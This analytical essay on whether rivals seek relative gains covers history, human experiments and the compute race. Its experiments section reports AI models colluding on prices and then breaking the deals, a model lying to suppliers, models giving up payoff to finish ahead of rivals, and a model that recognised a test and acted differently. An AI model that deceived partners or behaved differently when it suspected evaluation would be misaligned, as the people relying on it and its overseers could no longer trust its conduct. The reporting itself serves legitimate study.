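In the 1980s, Americans worried that Japan, an ally, would overtake them economically. A treaty committed the United States to defend Japan, American troops were stationed there, and neither government expected a war between them. Robert Reich, then at Harvard, asked groups of Americans to choose between two futures. In the first, the American economy grew by a quarter over ten years and Japan's grew by three quarters. In the second, both grew much more slowly and Japan finished only slightly ahead. Most groups preferred the second, but the economists did not. The survey was informal, and respondents did not have to give up any of their own income.

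Borrus and Zysman (1991) warned in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Defence officials worried especially about relying on foreign electronics. The Economic Policy Institute (1989) described an effort by the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, to stop further losses in American chipmaking and high-definition television, and called such government action unprecedented.

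Mastanduno asked how far these worries shaped policy in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), which compares American decisions on aircraft, satellites and HDTV.

In 1988 the American and Japanese governments agreed to develop a fighter for Japan, the FS-X, based on the American F-16. Members of Congress and Commerce Department officials objected that Japanese companies would learn enough to compete with American aircraft makers. The next year the new Bush administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American companies, and withheld some of the flight-control software. It did not cancel the project, partly because Japan might then have built a fighter alone, leaving American companies with none of the work.

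Japan's government bought satellites from Japanese companies to help them develop the technology. The United States threatened trade penalties, and in 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign companies compete to supply all but its research satellites. The threat helped American companies keep their lead, but it also brought them sales, so a government that cared only about absolute gains might have made the same threat.

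Japan had spent many years developing high-definition television (HDTV), and American electronics companies asked the US government for $1.35 billion in support to catch up. Their supporters argued that whoever made the new televisions would also dominate screens and chips. The White House refused because its economic officials opposed subsidies for chosen industries.

In Mastanduno's account, concern about Japan's relative gains influenced US policy on aircraft and satellites but not on HDTV. The threat from Japan was similar in each case, and the result depended largely on which officials had the most influence. In practice, officials argued within the government over how sensitive the state should be to relative gains, which Grieco calls k. A company or government directing an AI agent might have the same argument about how much weight the agent should give to relative gains.

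Washington's fear about HDTV also turned out to be mistaken. In 1990 an American company, General Instrument, announced an all-digital system, and Japan's mostly analogue one soon looked obsolete. Cynthia Beltz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in 1993 that military planners can count foreign tanks, but commercial success depends on erratic technological change and on consumers' taste for products that do not exist yet. Japan's output fell from more than 70% of America's in 1995 to about 15% in 2023 at market exchange rates, which exaggerate the decline because the yen was unusually strong in 1995. A government that had given up much of its own growth to hold Japan back would have been guarding against something that did not happen.

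Liberman's main criticism of earlier research is that studies claiming to find concern about relative gains often failed to separate policies meant to protect a country's security from policies meant to make it richer. This criticism applies to the aircraft case. Aircraft makers need enormous investment before they sell anything, and the world market has room for only a few of them. A new Japanese competitor could have taken sales that American companies needed to cover their costs, so the United States had reason to resist it even if it did not mind Japan being rich.

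The case supports the view that rivals can keep competing for a limited market even when neither threatens to attack the other. It is weak evidence that rivals want to be ahead for its own sake, because the United States had other reasons to compete. American companies could lose business or go bankrupt, and the Soviet military threat made advanced electronics more important to the government. Two AI agents with secure holdings and no outside enemy would lack some of these reasons.

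### Racing for land

At noon on 22 April 1889, a gunshot started a race for plots, usually of 160 acres, in what is now Oklahoma. Settlers had waited at the border on horses and wagons, and whoever reached a plot first could claim it. The government opened other parts of Oklahoma in the same way over the next few years and distributed one large area by lottery.

Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, argued that settlers racing to claim free land can use up its value in the process. Suppose a plot will be worth $1,000 when a railway arrives, and that until then a settler loses $100 a year by living on it. An owner with secure title would stay away until the railway came. If the law gives the plot to its first occupant, somebody will move in a year early, somebody else will plan to arrive two years early, and so on. If we ignore interest, the race stops at ten years,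 when the losses equal the whole $1,000.

An agent is in the same position as the early settler if it launches slow probes towards the stars to get ahead of a rival when better probes will soon be available.

In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2019) studied the timing and location of more than 73,000 claims from five land rushes and a land lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, which implies that racing used up some of the land's value. In *The Costs of Free Land*, Bohanon and Coelho (1998) concluded that competition for the land used up some, and perhaps all, of the benefit of getting it free.

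Racing for land probably wasted less than popular accounts suggest. Land records show that far fewer people raced than newspapers reported, and settlers left about four fifths of the 3.5 million acres in the Cheyenne and Arapaho opening unclaimed. People do not need to race for ordinary land when there is plenty of it. AI systems might likewise have no need to race for stars, at least at first, but they would race immediately for the best orbits around the Sun.

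A race also wastes less when one competitor has a clear advantage. If one settler loses only $60 a year on the plot and everybody else loses $100, nobody else will come more than ten years early. The lower-cost settler can arrive just before then, lose about $600 and keep the other $400. *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier* (Libecap, 2006) makes the general point that racing does not use up all the value if competitors have different costs and the winner's rights are secure and permanent. So two equally capable AI agents could waste more in a race than a strong agent and a weak one would, though the weak one would probably get nothing.

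### Rules that reduced the waste

Much of the waste came from what the law required of settlers. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave up to 160 acres to a settler who lived on the land and improved it for five years. Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, describe how settlers in the dry West ploughed land better suited to grazing, and how other land laws led people to plant trees and build irrigation systems that made no economic sense. Many farms were also too small to support a family.

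Settlers who made their own rules avoided some of this waste. Those who arrived before the government had opened the land formed "claims clubs" that registered members' claims and settled disputes. The clubs generally did not demand unnecessary improvements, and some did not even require members to live on their land. Anderson and Hill explain the difference by noting that club members gained whatever they saved, while the politicians who wrote the homestead laws did not.

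Miners did something similar after gold was discovered in California in 1848. No law established who owned a claim, so they wrote rules for each camp as soon as 20 or 30 prospectors had gathered, according to Libecap. More than 600 camps across the West eventually had such rules. The miners in a typical camp had similar backgrounds and skills, and all of them stood to lose from fighting. In one Californian camp, large numbers of Mexican and American miners had very different ideas about law and justice, and they did not cooperate. That is a discouraging precedent for AI agents with conflicting goals, although an agreement between two agents has to satisfy fewer parties than one among 30 miners.

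Local rules also had limits. According to *Change in Private Property Institutions*, members of claims clubs eventually needed the government to give them legal title. The clubs could be unfair to outsiders, since some existed partly to stop anyone from bidding against their members at public land sales.

Governments have repeated the mistakes of homesteading when allocating newer resources. In the 1960s, Britain gave companies licences to look for oil in the North Sea based on how much exploration they promised. Anderson and Hill describe how a "going price" developed, measured in holes drilled, and how the minister sent back plans that offered too little. The companies eventually committed at least £80 million, some of it for wells that they would otherwise have drilled later or not at all. The United States instead auctioned its offshore oil rights for cash. An auction winner may also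 pay the full value of the rights, but the government can spend that money on something useful, whereas the labour and equipment used to drill an unnecessary well are wasted.

| Rule | How to win | What it wastes |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | Be faster or start earlier | Spending on speed, and arriving too soon |
| Occupy and improve | Arrive early and do the required work | The same, plus work that nobody needs |
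| Lottery | Be lucky | Less spending on speed, but winners may not be the best users |
| Equal shares | Have a recognised right to a share | Little, unless shares are the wrong size and hard to trade |
| Auction | Bid the most | Little, if somebody can define and protect what is for sale |

To auction star systems, AI agents would have to agree on a seller and on who received the money. Equal shares avoid both problems. Libecap notes that equal shares work best when nobody is already using the resource, which favours an agreement before the first launch. The allocation rule would be hard to change later. People in the American West built farms, towns and political careers around the first rules, and then resisted changing even those that worked badly.

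### Treaties that outlasted the power behind them

Most of the land that settlers raced for had belonged to Native American tribes, and the settlers' secure title depended on the government using force to take the land and to protect its new owners. Allen argues in *Giving Away an Empire* that the government accepted some waste because early settlement established American control of the frontier. The race was inefficient for the settlers, but it helped the government settle the land before its rivals could.

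In the mid-nineteenth century, several tribes on the Great Plains obtained treaty rights to very large areas because the United States was too weak to take the land outright. According to Allen and Leonard's *Late Homesteading* (2024), the government grew much stronger after the Civil War, railways made the land more valuable, and tribes refused to renegotiate. The government could now take the land without their agreement, and it began to do so.

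The government still worried that courts might give the land back. Allen and Leonard argue that it used homesteading to prevent this, because settlers with houses and farms were very hard to remove. In the 16 western states they studied, 63% of homesteads date from after 1895, when the government faced no serious military threat there. Homesteading was also concentrated on land where the government's legal claim was weakest. Once settlers were on the land, a court that ruled against the government could order it to pay but was unlikely to return the land.

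This history matters for any agreement that reserves resources for a slower agent. The treaties held while breaking them would have brought serious losses, and failed once one side had outgrown the other. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had taken the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877 without fair payment, and upheld an award of more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, which the government still holds. An indestructible agent could still object after losing its share, as the tribes have, but to keep that share it would need to be able to defend it or rely on an enforcer that the faster agent could not overrule.

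## Experiments with people and language models

Experimenters can remove the threat of force from a rivalry, which historians cannot do. Subjects in a laboratory usually never learn who the other players are, and they go home with their winnings when the session ends. So a subject who pays to keep another player from getting ahead can't be guarding against a later attack.

One way to compare the experiments is by how much a player would pay to destroy one dollar of a rival's money. A player who cares only about their own money would pay nothing. Under Grieco's formula, a player would pay at most k/(1 + k) dollars, which is 50 cents when k is 1. The agent in the earlier example that gave up 3 units to deny its rival 5 paid the equivalent of 60 cents per dollar.

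### Paying to finish ahead

Between 1959 and 1962, Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues ran some of the earliest laboratory studies of games in which both players could gain. Subjects often chose options that reduced their opponent's payoff more than their own, even in a game where each player earned more by cooperating, whatever the other did.

Psychologists also studied this behaviour with the "maximising difference game". In a common version, both players receive 6 points if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Refusing to cooperate therefore never earns a player more. If the other player cooperates, refusing reduces the player's own score by 1 point and the other's by 6, so the player gives up about 0.17 points for each point the other loses.

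Messick and Thorngate (1967), in *Relative Gain Maximization in Experimental Games*, varied whether subjects could see the other player's payoffs. Those who saw only their own mostly chose whatever paid them best, while those who saw both were more likely to try to earn more than the other player. But the stakes in such games are tiny, and students who play the same game dozens of times may start trying to win just to make it interesting.

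In Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), more than a hundred people, in groups of four, won money by betting, and some received extra money for no reason. Each could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of between 2 and 25 cents per dollar destroyed. About 62% of them did. When the price was higher, subjects destroyed less but generally spent more in total on doing so.

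Much of this burning was an attempt to reduce the wealth of richer subjects. Zizzo and Oswald found that the wealthier a subject was, the more of their money the others burned, and that many burners cared whether their target deserved the money. In related experiments, Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, classified 80% of those who burned or redistributed money as "rank egalitarian", meaning that they acted to level the ranking.

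*Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) found that the same motive led people both to take money away from others and to give it to them. In its game, 120 subjects received random incomes and could then pay 1 unit to take 3 away from somebody or to give somebody 3. About two thirds took money from someone at least once, and about three quarters gave some. They mostly took from high earners and gave to low earners.

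If AI agents shared a motive like this, followers would have a reason to act against a leader. The leader would have no reason to hold them back, and might even help them catch up.

Many people will also accept a smaller payoff so that somebody else can get ahead. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, by Charness and Rabin, subjects could take 400 units and give another person 400, or take 375 and give the other person 750. About half of the 80 subjects who faced this choice took 375. Charness and Rabin concluded that people care more about increasing everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences.

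### Spending too much to win

In a contest experiment, players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize that no one owns yet. They cannot take or damage what other players already have. Contests are therefore the closest laboratory match for agents that compete for unclaimed resources while their existing holdings are safe.

Many experimenters use the contest formula from earlier sections, with m equal to 1. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and want only money, each should spend 25. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed contest experiments and found that people spent more than predicted, with a median excess of 72%. At that rate, each player in the example would spend 43 and still win half of the time, so the average profit would fall from 25 to 7.

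A desire to get ahead could cause this overspending, but it would have to be very strong. Two players who would each pay up to p dollars to destroy a dollar of the other's money should each spend 25 × (1 + p) in this contest. To overspend by 72%, they would have to be willing to pay 72 cents to destroy a dollar, nearly three times the highest price that Zizzo and Oswald charged.

Besides the wish to earn more than others, Sheremeta lists enjoyment of winning, limited ability to work out the best choice, and biased judgement as explanations. In one experiment Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, and more than 40% of subjects still paid to win it. In a later eight-part study, Sheremeta (2016) found some support for all the main theories but identified impulsivity as the most important factor.

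These causes have different implications for AI agents. An agent that enjoyed winning might overspend in a race for an asteroid but not mind how rich its rival became, while one that planned carefully might not overspend at all. The 72% figure is therefore good evidence that people waste resources in contests, but weak evidence that a patient AI agent would.

### When the players are countries

Surveys can cover larger stakes, although respondents give up nothing by answering as they do. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked a representative sample of Americans about trade policies, varying whether Americans and people in the partner country gained or lost. Respondents put American gains ahead of total gains. Those who saw trade as a competition between countries sometimes preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner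 to one that helped both. This result supports Robert Reich's informal finding about Japan, and it comes from a much better method.

Brutger and Rathbun (2020), in *Fair Play?*, found a more limited concern. Americans thought deals fairest when both sides made equal concessions and received equal benefits. They reacted especially badly to deals that left the United States worse off than the other side, but did not object in the same way when it gained more. Both studies found that people dislike falling behind, but their results differ on how many would give up a shared benefit to increase a lead.

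Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that concern about relative gains varied with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people looked at relative gains when both sides stood to gain, and at their own losses when both stood to lose. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a similar pattern from a survey experiment during the trade dispute between China and the United States, in which relative gains mattered when both countries gained but not when the rival lost.

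Rousseau's result fits Powell's argument that a rival's gains matter when the rival is dangerous. But respondents already have views on which countries are dangerous, and a country they fear is usually also one they dislike and compete with. A survey that changes the country's name therefore changes fear, dislike and competition together, so it can't show how much concern about its gains would remain if an attack were impossible.

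The same gap between two sides may matter less as both get richer. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. Gains of 103 and 105 look almost equal, although they differ by as much as gains of 3 and 5. An AI agent that judged gaps as people do might ignore a rival's fixed lead but worry about a rival with a faster growth rate, since the ratio between them would keep rising.

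### Language models that can see a rival's points

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models will give up points to get ahead. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, to choose among four ways of giving points to themselves and another model. The table shows one set of options. Its last column shows what fraction of a point a model must be willing to give up to take one point from its rival for that option to be its best choice.

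| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Price that makes it the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Less than 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | More than 0.75 |

Each model chose an option, then learned whether it was ahead or behind and could change its choice. It could change again after seeing a choice the experimenters had assigned to the rival. The experimenters ran 896 of these conversations for each of three sets of options.

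Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B, which gives up 1 point to turn a two-point deficit into a three-point lead. Llama 4 Maverick moved on to options that gave up its own points to punish its rival heavily. Grok-3-mini mostly maximised its own points. In one conversation, a Qwen model cooperated at first, but after its rival made an aggressive choice, it gave up 4 points to lower the rival's score.

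These choices are difficult to interpret. In a second set of options, A gave the model 5 points and the other player 7, while B gave them 4 and 2. Mistral Small chose B and said the option was fair, so Ramamoorthy and colleagues described the model as cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also chose B, but the researchers described them as using ethical language to hide that they were seeking an advantage. Option A would have given both players more, and its two-point gap was no larger than B's. All three models therefore gave up a point to be ahead, whatever their stated reasons.

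The prompts may have encouraged this, because they presented the game as an evaluation and included whether each model was leading or lagging, which could make finishing ahead look like the task. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers described it as "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it. The researchers acknowledge that models may describe emotions they don't have. The models' choices in the game are better evidence than their questionnaire answers, but the models tested are now well behind the best.

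### Agents that share a resource

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues created GovSim in 2024 to see whether groups of language models could share a fishery or pasture without destroying it. Most couldn't, and even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version that lasts at most 12 rounds, with a pool of up to 100 units. Whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5 units.

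If five agents each take 10 units a round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and each agent can collect 120 units over the whole game. If they all take 20 in the first round, nothing is left and each ends with 20. An agent that takes 20 while the others take 10 gets a third of that round's harvest instead of a fifth, but leaves only 80 units for the next round.

*Theory of Scene* tells each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), the group aims to survive as long as possible while maximising the total harvest. Neither goal rewards an agent for finishing ahead of the others. Under either goal, overharvesting could come from rivalry or from poor planning. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in the original GovSim to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

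More reasoning doesn't always improve results. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reasoning models in an earlier experiment with a shared fund were more likely to let others pay and avoided paying to punish those who did not contribute, which lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's. This doesn't show that the models wanted to be ahead of the others, because within a single round, letting others pay both earns an agent more money and puts it ahead.

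GovSim's agents cannot attack one another, although a collapse ends the game for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a later version in which five agents share a fishery, write their own rules and can vote to expel a member. In the harshest setting, fishing can't support all five. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but then voted those laws down. They sometimes sacrificed others or themselves while expressing ethical concerns, and the experimenters could steer how willing they were to make these sacrifices.

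An energy-sharing experiment comes closer to a contest between agents that can't be removed. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users with private batteries and a shared reserve. If the reserve ran short, the public grid covered the difference, so no user dropped out. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as possible. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

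The reserve refilled fastest when half full. The four users together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each night. When the reserve could replace at least that much, the agents kept it healthy. In two harder conditions, it could replace at most 10 kilowatt-hours in one and 9.17 in the other. To meet the first limit, each user had to save only 0.25 of the 10 kilowatt-hours it used each night. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average over 24 rounds, after adjusting for any loss of capacity.

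| | Demand 10% above maximum replacement | Demand 20% above maximum replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 36% | 58% |
| Calculated selfish agents, each round worth 90% of the one before | 36% | 58% |
| Calculated selfish agents, each round worth 95% of the one before | 0% | 0% |

The models drained the reserve and so ended up with less electricity later. Selfish agents with little patience would do the same, but with enough patience they would preserve the reserve for their own benefit. The models probably weren't trying to beat each other, because none of them could tell whether it was ahead.

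This is evidence that agents can use up a shared resource without rivalry or fear of attack. An observer who saw only the falling reserve might wrongly think the agents were racing each other for it. The agents were small, cheap models, though, and more capable ones might plan further ahead.

### Competing businesses

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It tells the model that only its bank balance at the end will count. Vending-Bench Arena puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each still has its own score.

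Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each model and four games in which all three competed.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Share of the three balances alone | Share in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 42% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 27% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 31% | 30% |

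GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but competition didn't increase its share. All three models earned less than they did alone, 22% less in total, partly because they had to divide the customers at one location. With only four games, the small changes in share could easily be due to chance.

In the solo version, a model goes out of business if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. If the same rule applies in the arena, a price war could put a rival out of business. But all three had average balances of around $8,000 or more, so none was usually in much danger.

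In an earlier game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 wrote to each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it betrayed them by cutting its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who cites a TechCrunch report.

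Ordinary profit is enough to explain this, though it looks like a desire to win. Suppose 300 customers each buy one drink from the cheapest machine and split equally when prices match. If every model charges $2.15, each earns $65. If one lowers its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 drinks and earns $192. A model that did not care how its rivals fared would still break the agreement if it expected no retaliation.

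Small differences between models can change how they compete. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected the idea about thirty times and never took part, although it did lie to suppliers. Both models had the same opportunity and goal, so the situation alone doesn't determine what an agent will do.

In Andon Labs' more recent *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete with real money to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money in 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89. Claude's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of about $203.

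The model that spent the least won. Ranking by profit over 77 hours favors agents that don't invest, even if investment would pay off later, so the result is weak evidence of which model would grow fastest over a year.

### Copying people or following the prompt

People may care about rank because it once helped their ancestors survive and raise children. Natural selection depends on reproductive success relative to others, so people could still care about rank in a laboratory where it is useless. AI systems lack this evolutionary history, but they learn from human writing. They also follow instructions, which differed between the experiments.

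| Experiment | What the agents were asked to pursue | How a rival could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Ramamoorthy and colleagues | Points in an evaluation, with prompts about who was ahead | It couldn't |
| *Theory of Scene* | Own harvest over the long run | Only if the pool collapsed for everyone |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Own electricity supply | It couldn't |
| Andon Labs, Vending-Bench Arena | Own bank balance | Bankruptcy, if the solo rule applies |

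The experiment whose prompts drew attention to rank produced the clearest signs of models giving up some of their own payoff to get ahead. This fits Messick and Thorngate's finding about people who could see each other's payoffs, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models were trying to do what the prompt seemed to ask.

An experimenter can also assign the motive directly. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) describes a game, Port of Mars, in which each model player is told how much it values other players' rewards, on a scale from altruistic to competitive. A player counts as competitive if it would pay more than about 21 cents to reduce the others' average reward by a dollar. Players described as selfish proposed selfish trades far more often than players described as generous.

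Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. A model that suspects a test may hide or exaggerate its rivalry, so its behaviour in the simulation is an unreliable guide to what it would do with real factories.

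### Changing only whether rivals can be destroyed

None of these experiments isolates the effect of making rivals indestructible. A simple experiment could do so using the deal from the bargaining example. Two strangers, A and B, start with 10 units each, which the experimenter will exchange for cash. A decides whether to accept a deal that gives A 3 units and B 5. B can then press a button.

In half of the sessions, the button starts a fight that destroys 4 of the units the players hold. B has a 75% chance of winning after a deal and a 50% chance without one. The winner takes all the remaining units. In the other half, B loses 4 units by pressing the button, and A is unaffected. Both players know the rules, see both balances and meet only once. The instructions do not include words such as "rival" and "win".

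As in the bargaining example, B profits from attacking only after a deal. A player who wants only money should therefore refuse the deal in the dangerous sessions and accept it in the safe ones.

Anyone who refuses in the safe sessions pays 60 cents per dollar to stop B from getting ahead. Offering some players 1 unit instead of 3 would lower that price to 20 cents and reveal weaker preferences. With 120 people in A's position in the safe sessions, the experimenter could measure a refusal rate of 20% to within about seven percentage points.

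Language models could play the same game with instructions to collect as many units as possible. The experimenter would need many different models, because running one model repeatedly is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like recruiting many people. The story should also vary, presenting the units as fish, money or computing time, in case a model recognises the game. If a model refused only when the story sounded like a contest, the wording would be the likely cause. A model that refused in the safe version under every wording would probably also compete with an indestructible rival.

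## The present contest for chips, power and data centres

Companies and governments already compete over AI mainly by buying chips, securing electricity and building data centres. The United States and China have not bombed each other's data centres, partly because an attack could start a war. But these rivals are not indestructible, since their data centres are at known addresses and the companies can go bankrupt. The contest shows that rivals will put enormous effort into outgrowing each other, but people, not AI systems, make the decisions, and it can't show what rivals would do if attack were impossible.

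### Who has the compute

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records, sales estimates and company accounts, and counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

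Ownership is even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

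The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and foreign computers that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would raise China's share by about three percentage points. In America, too, some companies use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies.

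Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that starts with 10% of it and doubles its own capacity every year will see its share fall to about 4% after four years.

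China can't yet close the gap by using its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction are in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

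### What is scarce

The contest is closest to constant-sum when nobody can quickly make more of what the rivals need, as with chips in 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on new AI compute, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Until that capacity is built, any chip one buyer gets is unavailable to the others.

Electricity may become the tighter limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that electricity use by data centres of all kinds could more than double by 2030, and that the United States and China would account for 80% of the growth.

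China has a seventh of America's compute but has the advantage in power. It generates twice as much electricity as the United States, where some states are resisting new data centres over their cost and environmental effects. If chips became plentiful before electricity did, China's share of compute could grow without either side inventing anything.

A fast-growing AI lab can also be limited by the world's supply of compute. The leading labs do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing theirs faster than the world total. Suppose a lab has 10% of the total and grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share doubles every year and reaches 80% after three years. The share can't double again, so from then on the lab can grow little faster than the total. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1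 trillion a year, so it would be hard to pay for the total to grow much faster.

### Why companies commit so much money

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that spending falls before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). These commitments up to 2030 average about $105 billion a year, considerably more than the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

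Ordinary business reasons explain much of this. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and mainly blamed compute it had bought at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long contracts. A company that expected demand to keep growing would want long contracts even if it had no competitors.

Competition adds pressure in two ways. Anthropic's price reductions and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests they may have been a response to rivals' price cuts. A long contract also takes capacity that a rival might have bought. A company that has signed contracts this large has to grow to pay for them. An indestructible agent might sign similar contracts, but it would not have to keep growing to survive.

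Chinese companies are spending far less than American ones. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. The four American companies' combined planned spending per year is about 37 times Alibaba's. The Chinese government also spends heavily on technology, so private investment alone understates China's effort.

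### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to get round the limits on electricity and land by putting AI chips in space. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, and Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of solar-powered satellites that would carry Google's AI chips and exchange data by laser. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. It calculated that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, because it is in sunlight almost all the time.

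SpaceX's plan is much larger. In January 2026 the company asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. It described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne. That would add 100 gigawatts a year, about ten times what all the world's AI chips needed at the time.

Plans for orbital data centres depend on cheap launches. Google estimated that they might cost about as much to run as data centres on Earth if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. Chips in orbit also have to survive radiation, and they can lose heat only by radiating it away.

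Sunlight would not be scarce at this scale. To produce 100 gigawatts, panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity would need to cover about 290 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the area of Greater London. Convenient orbits are more limited. The best ones follow the line between day and night, and crowding an orbit raises the risk of collision for every satellite in it.

Satellites also need radio frequencies, except when they communicate with each other by laser. Under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates frequencies, whoever files first generally gets priority. Filing early therefore gives a company a small first-mover advantage in space, long before anyone can build a Dyson swarm. After filing, the operator of a large constellation has nine years to launch a tenth of it and 14 years to launch all of it. The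 Homestead Act set similar conditions for settlers, and these deadlines could likewise reward companies for launching equipment before it is worth having.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For years the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that this "sliding scale" was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of these technologies, including advanced chips. The next month the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

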